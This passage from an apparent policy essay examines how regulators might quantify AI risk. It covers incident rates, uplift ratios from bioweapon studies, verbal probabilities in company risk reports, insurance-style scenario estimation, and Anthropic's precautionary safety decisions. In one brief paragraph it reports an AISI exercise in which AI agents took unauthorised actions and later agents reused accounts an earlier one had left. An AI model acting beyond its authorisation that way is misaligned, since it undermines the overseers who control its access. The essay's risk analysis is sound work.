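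Counting incidents is less objective than it looks, because the rate depends on what one divides by. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was probably impossible. In the AISI exercise, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions, or about 21%, but these nine were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A repeat of the exercise could therefore produce a very different share.

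A controlled study measures a ratio, and estimating the risk from it requires a starting risk that nobody knows. Suppose that ten malicious novices a year try to make a pathogen and each has a 0.01% chance of success. If a model makes each of them 4.16 times as likely to succeed, which is Zhang's ratio, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. With 100 novices and a 0.1% chance each, the same ratio raises it from about 10% to 34%. Both calculations also assume that the ratio applies to success in a laboratory, although Zhang measured accuracy on a computer task.

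Companies often use words where a regulator might want numbers. Anthropic's risk report argues through a chain of claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that any resulting catastrophe is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance that such misalignment occurs and mitigation fails is 2%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%. Both are reasonable readings, and the tenfold difference between them could easily determine whether a safeguard passes the break-even rule.

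Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic procedure, which they call dark speculation. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and the cost of each. They then repeat the process, so that events gradually move from the unimagined to the imagined. The model underneath is a standard one from insurance:

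X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. If catastrophes arrive independently of their size, the expected yearly loss is the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss. One event every 50 years with an average loss of $50 billion comes to $1 billion a year.

Their precedent is terrorism insurance, where the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers can estimate the damage because they know which buildings they cover and how caesium behaves, but the government did not ask them how likely the bomb was. A good scenario for an AI-assisted cyberattack could similarly supply H, the size of the harm in the break-even rule, and the regulator could then calculate the break-even probability.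 The estimate of the actual probability would still rest on judgment. Vivid stories tend to seem more likely than they are, which is one reason to keep the writers and the underwriters apart. The writers also cannot know how many scenarios they have missed.

### Two decisions made on anticipation

Anthropic has twice acted on a risk that it had not shown to exist. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, including filters for dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model crossed the threshold requiring these protections. It had ruled this out for earlier models but concluded that it could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

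A regulator with the burden of proof could not directly copy Anthropic's reasoning that "we cannot rule it out." That reasoning is close to OSHA's presumption in 1978 that no level of benzene was safe, which the Supreme Court rejected. It suits someone who has to prove safety, a burden Anthropic had in effect placed on itself. Anthropic also had some positive evidence of risk. In one of its trials, novices who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as those with only the internet.

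The laboratory trial published in 2026, which tested models from around the same time, estimated a modest benefit from LLMs but could exclude neither a large benefit nor none at all, so it did not prove Anthropic wrong. If Anthropic had waited for the trial, it would have waited nine months and still been unable to rule out the risk. Under those conditions, it was sensible to adopt filters that affect few legitimate users and could be relaxed if better evidence arrived. Similarly, OpenAI strengthened the testing of its safeguards before releasing Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level.

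The second decision relied even more openly on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. On 10 November 2026 the company announced in an amended S-1, a document filed before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

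"May reasonably be anticipated" fits this decision best of the American triggers, because it allows a finding about the future based on a trend. But the trend here is short, and most of the evidence for it is confidential. Rapid progress also attracts investors, and disclosing a risk protects a company if shareholders later sue, so the statement in the securities filing is weak proof that research will accelerate as Anthropic expects. It would be more useful to a regulator in a dispute with Anthropic itself, because the company could hardly dismiss a development as purely hypothetical after telling investors to expect it.
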